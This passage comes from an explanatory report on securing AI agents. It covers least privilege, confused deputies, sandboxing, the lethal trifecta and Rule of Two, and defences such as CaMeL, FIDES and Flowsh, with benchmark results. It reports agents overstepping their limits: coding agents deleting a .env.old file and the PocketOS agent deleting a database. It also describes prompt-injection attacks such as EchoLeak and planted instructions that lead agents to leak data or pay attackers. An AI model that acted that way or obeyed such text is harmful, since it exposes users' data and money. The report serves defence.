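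This kind of overreach also occurs in other products. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harmless task during which three of four coding agents destroyed a file named `.env.old`. Users rarely list every action that is off limits, so agents have to infer the limits from context.

### Identity and credentials

A company can't limit an agent separately from an employee if they share an account, as the shop's invoice agent and clerk do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 paper by the Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber agencies (six agencies from five countries in all), recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The company keeps a registry of agents and refuses access to any agent or key that isn't on it. The shop could then see which refunds the agent issued, give it fewer permissions than the clerk, and switch it off without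 locking the clerk out.

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't by itself limit what it can do. An agent with its own administrator account can do as much damage as one that uses a person's. Anyone who steals the agent's key can also act as the agent, and the logs will look normal.

Whether to allow a request also depends on whom the agent is acting for. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the usual login standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a machine. The shop's agent acts for a different customer in each conversation, so knowing that a request came from the agent isn't enough to decide whether to allow it.

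OpenAI recommends tying access to the task as well. When someone gives the agent a task, the company's software issues a task token that records who asked and what the task allows. The agent's scaffolding exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that allows only one action on one resource. For the shop, this could be a credential to refund a specific order once. Another service can hold the credential so that it never enters the text the model reads.

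Credentials like these make a forgotten or stolen token much less useful, but their short life does little against a fast mistake. A credential that lasted only five minutes would have stayed valid throughout PocketOS's nine-second deletion, so restricting what a credential can do matters more than how soon it expires. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent may leave a valid token with another service, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way, so the team has to do both during an incident.

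### The confused deputy and checks on every request

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges can exploit. The six agencies give the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent. To avoid delays, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and sends carefully worded requests through the agent to change contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user couldn't. The attack takes longer to notice because the logs show what looks like a trusted agent doing its job.

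Checking the agent's identity again wouldn't help, because it is genuine throughout. The payment system also needs to check whether the party behind each request has the right to make it, and whether the payment fits the task. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission at every request, because permission granted when the agent started may no longer be right.

Popular toolkits for building agents leave developers to check whether the values in an agent's request are permitted. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none makes this check by default. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code carried out a request to send payouts to an attacker's account because the tool existed and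 the request had the right format.

Mellafe Zuvic then added a check that compared the account with a list written by the merchant. It refused the same request and blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, as well as all 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that could read the reason for each refusal. An earlier version, which compared the payment amount with a ceiling, had a bug. Someone could pass the check by entering `NaN` ("not a number"), because software treats "`NaN` is greater than 100" as false. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but somebody has to write it correctly. The rules also have to come from outside the model, because if the model can add accounts to the list, a planted instruction can get the attacker's account added.

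Telling a model which tools it may use is simpler than restricting its access, but less reliable. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested three models and found that they selected forbidden tools in 48% to 68% of adversarial scenarios, even after explicit instructions not to. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt cut the violation rate to 4% at best. Removing the forbidden tools from the model's view cut it to zero by design, although this can't prevent misuse of the remaining tools.

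*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether models can work out permissions for themselves. Each of its 100 tasks has two versions. The request is nearly always the same in both, but company records make it permissible in only one. To pass, an agent must complete the work in that version and do no harm in the other. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. Reading protected information too early accounted for 78.3% of violations, such as opening a supplier's bank details before checking that the company had verified the supplier. Two configurations of GPT 6.2 rarely did this but refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

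On 12 tasks from a separate set, four models had success rates between 30.6% and 86.1%. Naming the checks to perform raised all four rates to at least 97.2%. The models could usually apply a rule once somebody pointed it out, but they often didn't look for it. Zhao and Lin treat the model's judgement as one layer alongside technical enforcement. The shop's lookup tool should block a restricted record before the model reads it, because refusing to share it with the customer afterwards doesn't undo the reading.

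### Isolation and network limits

A sandbox can restrict which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. The six agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file on the company's devices. A dishonest employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes the evidence. In a sandbox without write access to the logs, the agent could not delete it. At PocketOS, a sandbox containing only the files for the staging task might have kept the broad token out of the agent's reach.

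OpenAI warns that scaffolding doesn't necessarily isolate an agent, so a buyer should ask what does isolate it. Even a working sandbox has to contain something useful, which the agent can damage. The agent may also have tools that run outside the sandbox, like the email tool in the OpenClaw example. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that isolation had failed in practice.

Limits on outgoing traffic restrict where an agent can send data. A coding agent might connect only to the company's code repository and an approved library of software packages. Planted instructions to send customer records to an unknown website, or to download a program from it, would then fail.

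These limits work less well when an approved destination serves several purposes. PocketOS's agent may have needed to reach Railway for its staging work, and a rule allowing connections to Railway would also have allowed the deletion. An attacker can also open an account on a company-approved code-hosting site and receive stolen data there. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers protect against leaks through web addresses with a narrower rule that prevents agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already publicly indexed.

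### Placing a control close to the effect

OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Its example is a coding agent that a developer asks to fix a bug. The agent may read a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which proposes a change for others to review. It may not put code into production. But the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test.

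The developer could tell the agent to ignore such instructions, but OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence, so rules in the repository and the package system block the unsafe changes. The agent's credential lets it propose a fix but not merge it, and network limits help contain anything else it tries. The agent might still waste time or propose a harmful change, but the change can't reach production by itself.

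A rule in the repository works better than one in the agent's scaffolding because every change has to pass through the repository, whichever tool sends it. A safeguard that covers only one route can be bypassed, as happened in the PocketOS accident. Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but the agent used the API, where the delay didn't apply. Railway later extended the delay to API deletions.

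The shop can follow the same advice by setting its refund cap in the payment company's settings, if those settings allow it. The cap would then hold even if the agent found the payment key and called the payment company directly. The agent's account must not be able to change the cap, or a hijacked agent could raise it before issuing refunds.

Systems that enforce these rules often have little information about the agent's task. A payment system can check the amount and the supplier, but not whether anyone asked the invoice agent to renew a document-signing subscription. A repository can require tests to pass, but it can't check whether the change fixes the right bug. To enforce limits that depend on an action's purpose, the company also needs a check that compares the action with the agent's assigned task.

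### What researchers have measured

Researchers are building checks that limit what an agent can access and do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into five questions. Which tools can the agent see? Does the current step need the tool it has selected? Are the values in the request, such as the recipient and amount, allowed? How much of the result should the model receive? If the agent passes work to another agent, how much access should it pass along?

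In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system that issues a separate permission for each request. The agent submits a request with a stated purpose, and ordinary software checks the request against a written policy. If the request passes, the software issues a signed token, which a gateway checks before running the tool. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already have permission to check the balance. The software also rejects a recipient whose name comes only from untrusted text. An agent can delegate a token to another agent, but the delegated token can't last longer or allow more uses than the original.

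The system also keeps a trust score for each agent. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, the agent loses write access after the second and all its permissions after the third. The score recovers slowly because each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. With these settings, one mistaken refusal would block payments until the agent had produced 79 normal results.

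*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) derives permissions from the user's request instead of a policy for the whole application. A separate language model reads the request and the trusted tool descriptions, but no untrusted text, and lists the permissions the task needs. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's requests against the list. If a legitimate step is missing, another model can approve adding it. The software enforces the list, but the models that write and extend it can make mistakes.

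Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the text contains planted instructions. They also used other sets of attacks:

| System and model | Test | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | Change in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | −7.2 points |
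| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent (harmful actions and data theft) | 12.0% → 0% | −2.0 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | −2.0 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | MCPTox (malicious tool descriptions) | 38.1% → 6.1% | −1.8 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3% → 29.4% | −1.3 points |

These are large reductions for a modest loss of completed work. But the zeros apply only to the attacks tested, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. They also wrote AgentCap's policies by hand, using the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. Writing policies would be harder for a company whose employees make unexpected requests. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy did not check a sensitive value or label an untrusted field.

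The AgentLAB result better indicates what a patient attacker might achieve. The attacker spreads instructions over several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the work, and ToolFence's reviewer may then approve an overly broad permission. In a separate test, ToolFence wrongly allowed some payments because the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, described as belonging to a new landlord. Checking where the number came from could not have caught this, since it came from the user's request.

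Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence with individual parts removed. Without the checks on values such as the recipient, the attack success rate on Llama 3.3-70B rose from 5.1% to 24%. When the system could not add permissions during a task, the rate stayed at about 5%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence. A permission list fixed at the start blocked too many steps that turned out to be necessary.

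### When nobody knows the task in advance

The drop in completed tasks reflects a general difficulty with least privilege. A program that prints delivery labels does the same job every day, so the shop can work out what access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can perform many different kinds of function, as if it were every possible program at once. Nobody can list in advance all the access such an agent will need.

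*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores code. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A token limited to those tools and that repository would be safer, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix some code or work in another repository. The user therefore has to choose between a token that is too broad for most tasks and frequent interruptions to approve more access.

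Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Models also can't reliably predict what access a task requires. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites research in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need.

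*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic about setting permissions for each task. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions each time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends basing permissions on the current task instead of on a lasting agent identity.

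Task-based permissions work only as well as the text describes the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) had to rewrite vague requests from AgentDojo before testing its permission system. One request included the phrase "necessary channels" without identifying the channels. Software that grants exact permissions has to get clarification or refuse such a request.

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's access expand and shrink as it works. It starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowed permissions expire, and the agent pays for them from a budget that refills over time. Powerful permissions cost more, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The price also rises as the agent approaches a combination of powers that the company forbids:

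*multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)*

If the combination has three parts, the multiplier is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. The software always refuses the third, however much of the budget remains. The agent can see how much of its budget each tool would use and choose one that uses less, but the software enforces the budget either way. The proposal is untested, and its weights are administrative choices, not measurements of risk. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget.

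Companies can avoid part of the problem by giving each agent a narrower job. The six agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. In the shop, one agent could answer questions with read-only access to the customer's own orders, and another could handle refunds. Each agent's permissions would be much easier to list than a general assistant's. The refund tool would still have to check every order and amount, because if the refund agent trusted messages from the question-answering agent, a customer could use the refund agent as a confused deputy.

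## Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive data and actions

Splitting the shop's agent into one that answers questions and one that handles refunds also separates permissions that are dangerous together. An agent allowed to read customers' addresses and send email can be tricked into emailing those addresses to an attacker, although each permission is acceptable alone.

Tightening each permission separately doesn't solve this. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that always allowing a public website is insecure, because a web address can carry confidential data, and always blocking the site stops useful work. To decide correctly, the software has to know what the agent read before it made the request.

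### EchoLeak

The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's confidential data by sending one email to an employee. Copilot could read the employee's messages and any files the employee could open (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The attack could also reach earlier chats with Copilot, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

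The attack worked without the employee opening the email or clicking on anything. Copilot searches the mailbox when it answers questions, so the email could sit there until the employee asked about a subject it mentioned, such as the company's leave policy. Copilot then retrieved the email along with genuine documents, which put the planted instructions in the same prompt as the confidential data. Displaying the answer sent the data out, because the employee's app automatically loaded content that the answer pointed to. The attack got past Microsoft's detector for planted instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of permitted sites.

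Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes some links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. The second change separates untrusted text from company data, but Copilot may then miss an email that the employee needs.

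Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft from an AI product in real use. That description is most accurate if it means theft without a click, because when the flaw became public, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar, later flaw called ShadowLeak, in which an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected the theft. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed another Copilot flaw that could leak information.

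### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data, and advises users never to combine them. People can easily do so by accident when they connect tools from different makers, and a single tool can even have all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub that could read public posts by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

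In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. It is meant to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. The two rules compare as follows:

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | "Exposure to untrusted content" | A: the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Sensitive access | "Access to your private data" | B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
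| Outward effect | It can "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data" | C: it "can change state or communicate externally" |
| What to do | Avoid having all three | Allow at most two in one session, or supervise the agent |

To "change state" means to alter something, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context (the text the model works from). Meta says the agent must not run autonomously if a job needs all three properties in one session. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

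Meta gives an example for each permitted pair. A travel assistant can search the web and use private details (A and B) if a person confirms every booking and the assistant opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely (A and C) if its browser isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent can change a company's live systems (B and C) if a filter lets in only text by trusted authors. An agent can also switch pairs during a session. It might research a question on the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

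The main difference between the two rules is that the trifecta covers only stolen data, while the Rule of Two also counts changes of state. It therefore includes harms that may leak nothing, such as paying a stranger or deleting a database. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. For example, if the shop had an agent that read public reviews and posted replies on the shop's page, an instruction planted in a review could make it announce a false product recall. Meta accepted the criticism and relabelled the diagram.

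Agents with the other pairs can do harm too. A copilot with only A and B can still return a false account number before a bank transfer, as in Kliger's example. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had B and C, and no attacker was involved. According to Meta's article, the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or misinformation in its answers. It is best used as a minimum safeguard against the worst results of prompt injection.

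The Rule of Two also treats each property as either present or absent, although the possible harm varies by degree. The shop's customer-service agent has all three properties, but the lookup limit and the refund cap remove much of the danger in B and C. A strict reading of the rule would require someone to supervise this agent with or without those limits.

### Six design patterns

Many useful jobs need all three properties, and neither rule explains how to do them safely without constant approval. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They describe six ways to build an agent that follows this principle at least in part:

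| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Word a request so that the model picks the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
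| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about the attacker's own document wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Supply a false value that the plan then uses |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
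| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into, for example, a database query | Influence the query, but not the later reply |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. A shop's version might be able to display the returns policy, send a link to the customer's last order or pass a refund request to a member of staff. It would be very hard to hijack in a harmful way, but it couldn't read the order and discuss it with the customer, which may be what the shop wanted an agent for.

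The map-reduce pattern suits work on many documents. If the shop's clerk wants this month's invoices sent to the accountant, a separate model can read each file and output only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file classified as an invoice, but can't use it to make the agent read other files. The attacker gains little, since they could have sent a fake invoice anyway.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, allows more complicated work. Suppose the clerk asks an agent to find a supplier's email address in a letter and send the supplier a stock list. The planning model calls a second model, known as the *quarantined* model, to find the address. Ordinary software stores the address under a placeholder such as `$VAR`, and the planning model outputs a command to email the list to `$VAR` without receiving the address. The software fills in the address when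 it sends the email.

Nothing in the letter can add a step to this plan. But if the letter is forged, `$VAR` may contain the attacker's address, and the plan would then send the stock list there. To prevent this, the software has to check the data passing through the plan as well as the order of the steps.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from 2025, adds that check. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.

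According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter also records each value's sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the tool's policy. The shop's policy could require that the recipient of a stock list come from the clerk's request or the shop's address book. The interpreter would then refuse to email the list to an address found in a letter.

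A practical drawback of planning before reading is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's results before any results exist, so it needs their format in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add the format to every tool description before CaMeL performed reasonably. They consider this modest work that a developer does once for each set of tools.

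They also found a weakness in dividing a job among several agents, as the shop might. Each agent treats a message from another agent as a trusted request. In their experiment, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second organised the work and a third sent messages, and CaMeL protected all three. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the organising agent included the planted text in its request to the third agent, which then planned an extra email to the attacker.

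The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output. In the shop, the question-answering agent could then pass on a customer's message as data but not as an order to pay a refund.

### A labelled data flow

CaMeL is one form of *information-flow control*, an older security method in which software labels data, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before anything leaves or changes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which applies the method more directly. FIDES gives every piece of data an *integrity* label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which lists who may read it.

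When the agent combines data, the result takes the more cautious label of each kind. It is trusted only if every part is trusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If the owner and manager may read the complaints, and the owner, manager and accountant may read the customer list, the confidentiality label for a text that uses both is:

*{owner, manager} ∩ {owner, manager, accountant} = {owner, manager}*

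Two policies use these labels. The first permits a consequential action only if the request for it is trusted, meaning no untrusted text could have influenced the model's decision. The second permits the agent to send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to summarise this week's complaints and send the summary to the manager. One complaint contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. An ordinary agent with these labels would proceed as follows:

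| Step | Integrity of the agent's context | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the complaints | Untrusted | Owner, manager |
| The planted instruction leads it to read the customer list | Untrusted | Owner, manager |
| It requests an email to the stranger containing the list | Untrusted: the first policy refuses | The stranger is not a reader: the second policy refuses |

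Either policy would have been enough, and neither required detecting that the complaint was malicious. However, the first policy would also block the summary that the owner asked for. The manager is allowed to read the summary, but the agent can't send it because reading a complaint made its context untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by storing the complaints in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name, so the planner's context remains trusted. The planner calls a quarantined model to summarise the complaints, and FIDES stores the summary in a second variable with the same labels as the first. The planner then requests a message to the manager containing the second variable. The decision to send and the choice of recipient both come from the owner's request, and the policy can allow the body of a message to be untrusted. The manager is also on the list of readers, so FIDES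 sends the summary. The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which has no access to the customer list and can't send email.

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what the text says. For example, the owner may want the agent to arrange a meeting only if an email asks for one. Costa and colleagues suggest giving the planner only a yes-or-no answer, since one bit is too small to contain an instruction. This seems reasonable for meetings, but a dishonest customer may be able to get a refund with just a false "yes" to the question of whether a kettle arrived broken, so the refund tool's own limits still matter.

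### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the same set of simulated tasks that the AgentCap and ToolFence teams used. With GPT-4o as the model, the percentages of harmless tasks completed and the number of successful attacks were:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
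| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. Averaged over the four groups, task completion fell from 84% with no protection to 50% with FIDES, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same policies. Task completion fell less with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and, on average, beat the ordinary agent under the same policies by 16 percentage points.

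Some tasks fail because the policies work as intended. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by making a payment. FIDES treats the file as untrusted and blocks the payment. It would also block payments by the shop's invoice agent, because suppliers write the invoices. The shop would have to check each invoice against something it trusts, such as its own purchase order, or ask a person to approve it.

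The test also favoured the defence. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company labelling its own systems doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues have since tested it on newer models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Results differed widely between models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% without CaMeL to 0.5% with separate protection and zero with multi-CaMeL, while no attack succeeded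 against GPT-5.5 even without protection.

That result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to their target. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got around GPT-5.5's defences. For recent models, then, AgentDojo is more useful for measuring how much a defence hinders an agent's work than how much protection it adds. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest.

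### Successors in 2026

FIDES works with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as sending an email. Coding agents mostly use a *shell*, a command line that can start any program on the computer, and nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. Flowsh, a research prototype by Kim and colleagues, therefore watches each command as it runs. It records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds file changes in a separate layer until they pass the policy, and blocks forbidden network requests.

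Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so the labels last from one session to the next. If the shop's agent did the same, a note based on a customer's message would still count as untrusted when the agent read it a month later.

Kim and colleagues tested security more harshly than AgentDojo does. They assumed that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model produced. With no protection, all 51 such attacks succeeded. Flowsh blocked all 40 that reached the model, without asking anyone for approval. This is strong evidence for the design because the result doesn't depend on how well the model they used, GPT-6.2 Sol, resists planted instructions.

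They also divided 17 office tasks by the kind of data each one needed and ran every task three times:

| Data the task needs | Runs completed with a person to ask | Runs completed with nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

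The whole loss comes from tasks that mix untrusted text with confidential data, the mixture Willison and Meta warn about. These make up more than half of the tasks, and Kim and colleagues designed them to resemble everyday work. The "person" in the test was an approver who never made a mistake, so a company with real staff should expect worse results. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming and system tasks, Flowsh without approvals completed 61.8%, compared with 77.9% for an agent with no restrictions.

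Other 2026 designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness or cover more situations. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the model that handles untrusted text use tools, and restricts those tools only after the model has read some of that text. *SPA* extends information-flow control to agents that keep working across many requests. *CaMeLoT* adds ways to verify a plan before it runs.

It is hard to find evidence that companies use full information-flow control in widely sold products. Vendors have clearly adopted simpler defenses. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated data theft, and says that the makers usually fixed the problem by blocking the route the data took out. Microsoft reportedly offers an option to keep external messages out of Copilot, which removes the untrusted text instead. Each defense removes one part of the trifecta for everybody,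 without tracking what the agent has read.

### False content and other gaps

An attacker who only wants to deceive doesn't need to give the agent orders. A planted sentence in a complaint could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, so the shop's manager would not hear about a batch of faulty kettles. This can happen with every label correct and no forbidden action taken. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the dual LLM pattern mathematically and also concludes that planted text can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong, which the plan then uses. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require the contents of a message to be trusted too. The agent could then no longer send summaries of outside emails.

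Planted text can also affect which of several planned steps the agent takes, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call "branch steering". If the owner's request says to refund broken kettles and reject other claims, the agent chooses between the two based on the customer's message. The customer can't add a third option, but can lie to get a refund. The attacker may also get text into the user's own request, which these designs trust, as happened with the false landlord's account number in the ToolFence test.

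FIDES controls the data that an agent sends, but an outsider can sometimes learn a secret from what the agent does. Suppose an agent checks a private list of suspected fraudsters, then emails a short form to ordinary customers and a long one to suspects. The forms contain nothing confidential, but anyone who gets the long one can work out that they are on the list. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES for leaving such leaks out of its guarantee, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* constructs a case in which a planted answer reveals a private value this way. Costa and colleagues left these leaks out deliberately. Stopping them all would mean forbidding nearly every outwardly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

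### Who writes the labels

All these guarantees depend on labels and policies that people have to write. People who know the data must decide who may read it, people who know the systems must decide which sources an outsider could write to, and developers must state what each tool will accept. Software can supply some of the labels. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although they acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. A mail system can also confirm some senders' addresses. A company could let a detector upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted, but the enforced limit would then be only as reliable as the detector.

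Labels that are too broad can mark harmful content as trusted or safe content as untrusted. Flowsh gives each website a single label, so everything on GitHub counts as equally trustworthy whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it. Its example settings mark sites that distribute software packages as trusted, because programmers could hardly work otherwise. Under those settings, a malicious package from a trusted site could read a confidential file and send it out if the agent had not already read anything untrusted. The Rust agent that downloads an attacker's package from the public library could cause such a leak.

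If people label cautiously instead, restrictions build up. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which combined data collects so many labels that they no longer distinguish anything. A busy agent would soon have read something untrusted and something confidential, and would then need approval for almost every action. It helps to label smaller units of data, such as each field of a record, but somebody has to define and maintain those labels.

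The shop's order database needs more than one trust label. The shop owns the database and controls who can log in to it, but customers type the delivery notes, and one of those notes may contain an instruction to pay a refund. The order numbers and prices can be labeled trusted, while the notes need to be labeled untrusted from the moment a customer types them.

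## Detectors and human approval

Labelling a delivery note as untrusted stops it from triggering a refund, but it doesn't show whether a customer's kettle arrived broken. A detector or a member of staff has to judge the customer's claim. Both make mistakes, and published tests now give a fair idea of how often.

### Where detectors sit

A company can place detectors at four points in an agent. An input detector classifies emails, web pages and tool results before the model processes them. An action detector checks each tool request before the scaffolding carries it out. An output detector checks the reply before the customer receives it. A fourth kind monitors the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text, which may show a recognisable pattern during an attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists this kind alongside input and output classifiers.

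Suppose a customer hides an instruction to refund somebody else's order. An input detector has to recognise the instruction, which the customer can word in any number of ways. An action detector only has to recognise that the refund doesn't fit the conversation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes a similar argument about a coding agent that sends secret keys to an outside address, which the user never asked it to do, whatever text prompted it. An output detector would run too late to stop the refund, but it could stop a reply containing another customer's address.

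When a detector raises an alarm, it can block the text or action, refer it to a person, or only add a warning. The input detector in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a warning and passes the suspicious text to the model. The agent can still use a web page that set off a false alarm, but a real planted instruction also reaches the model.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

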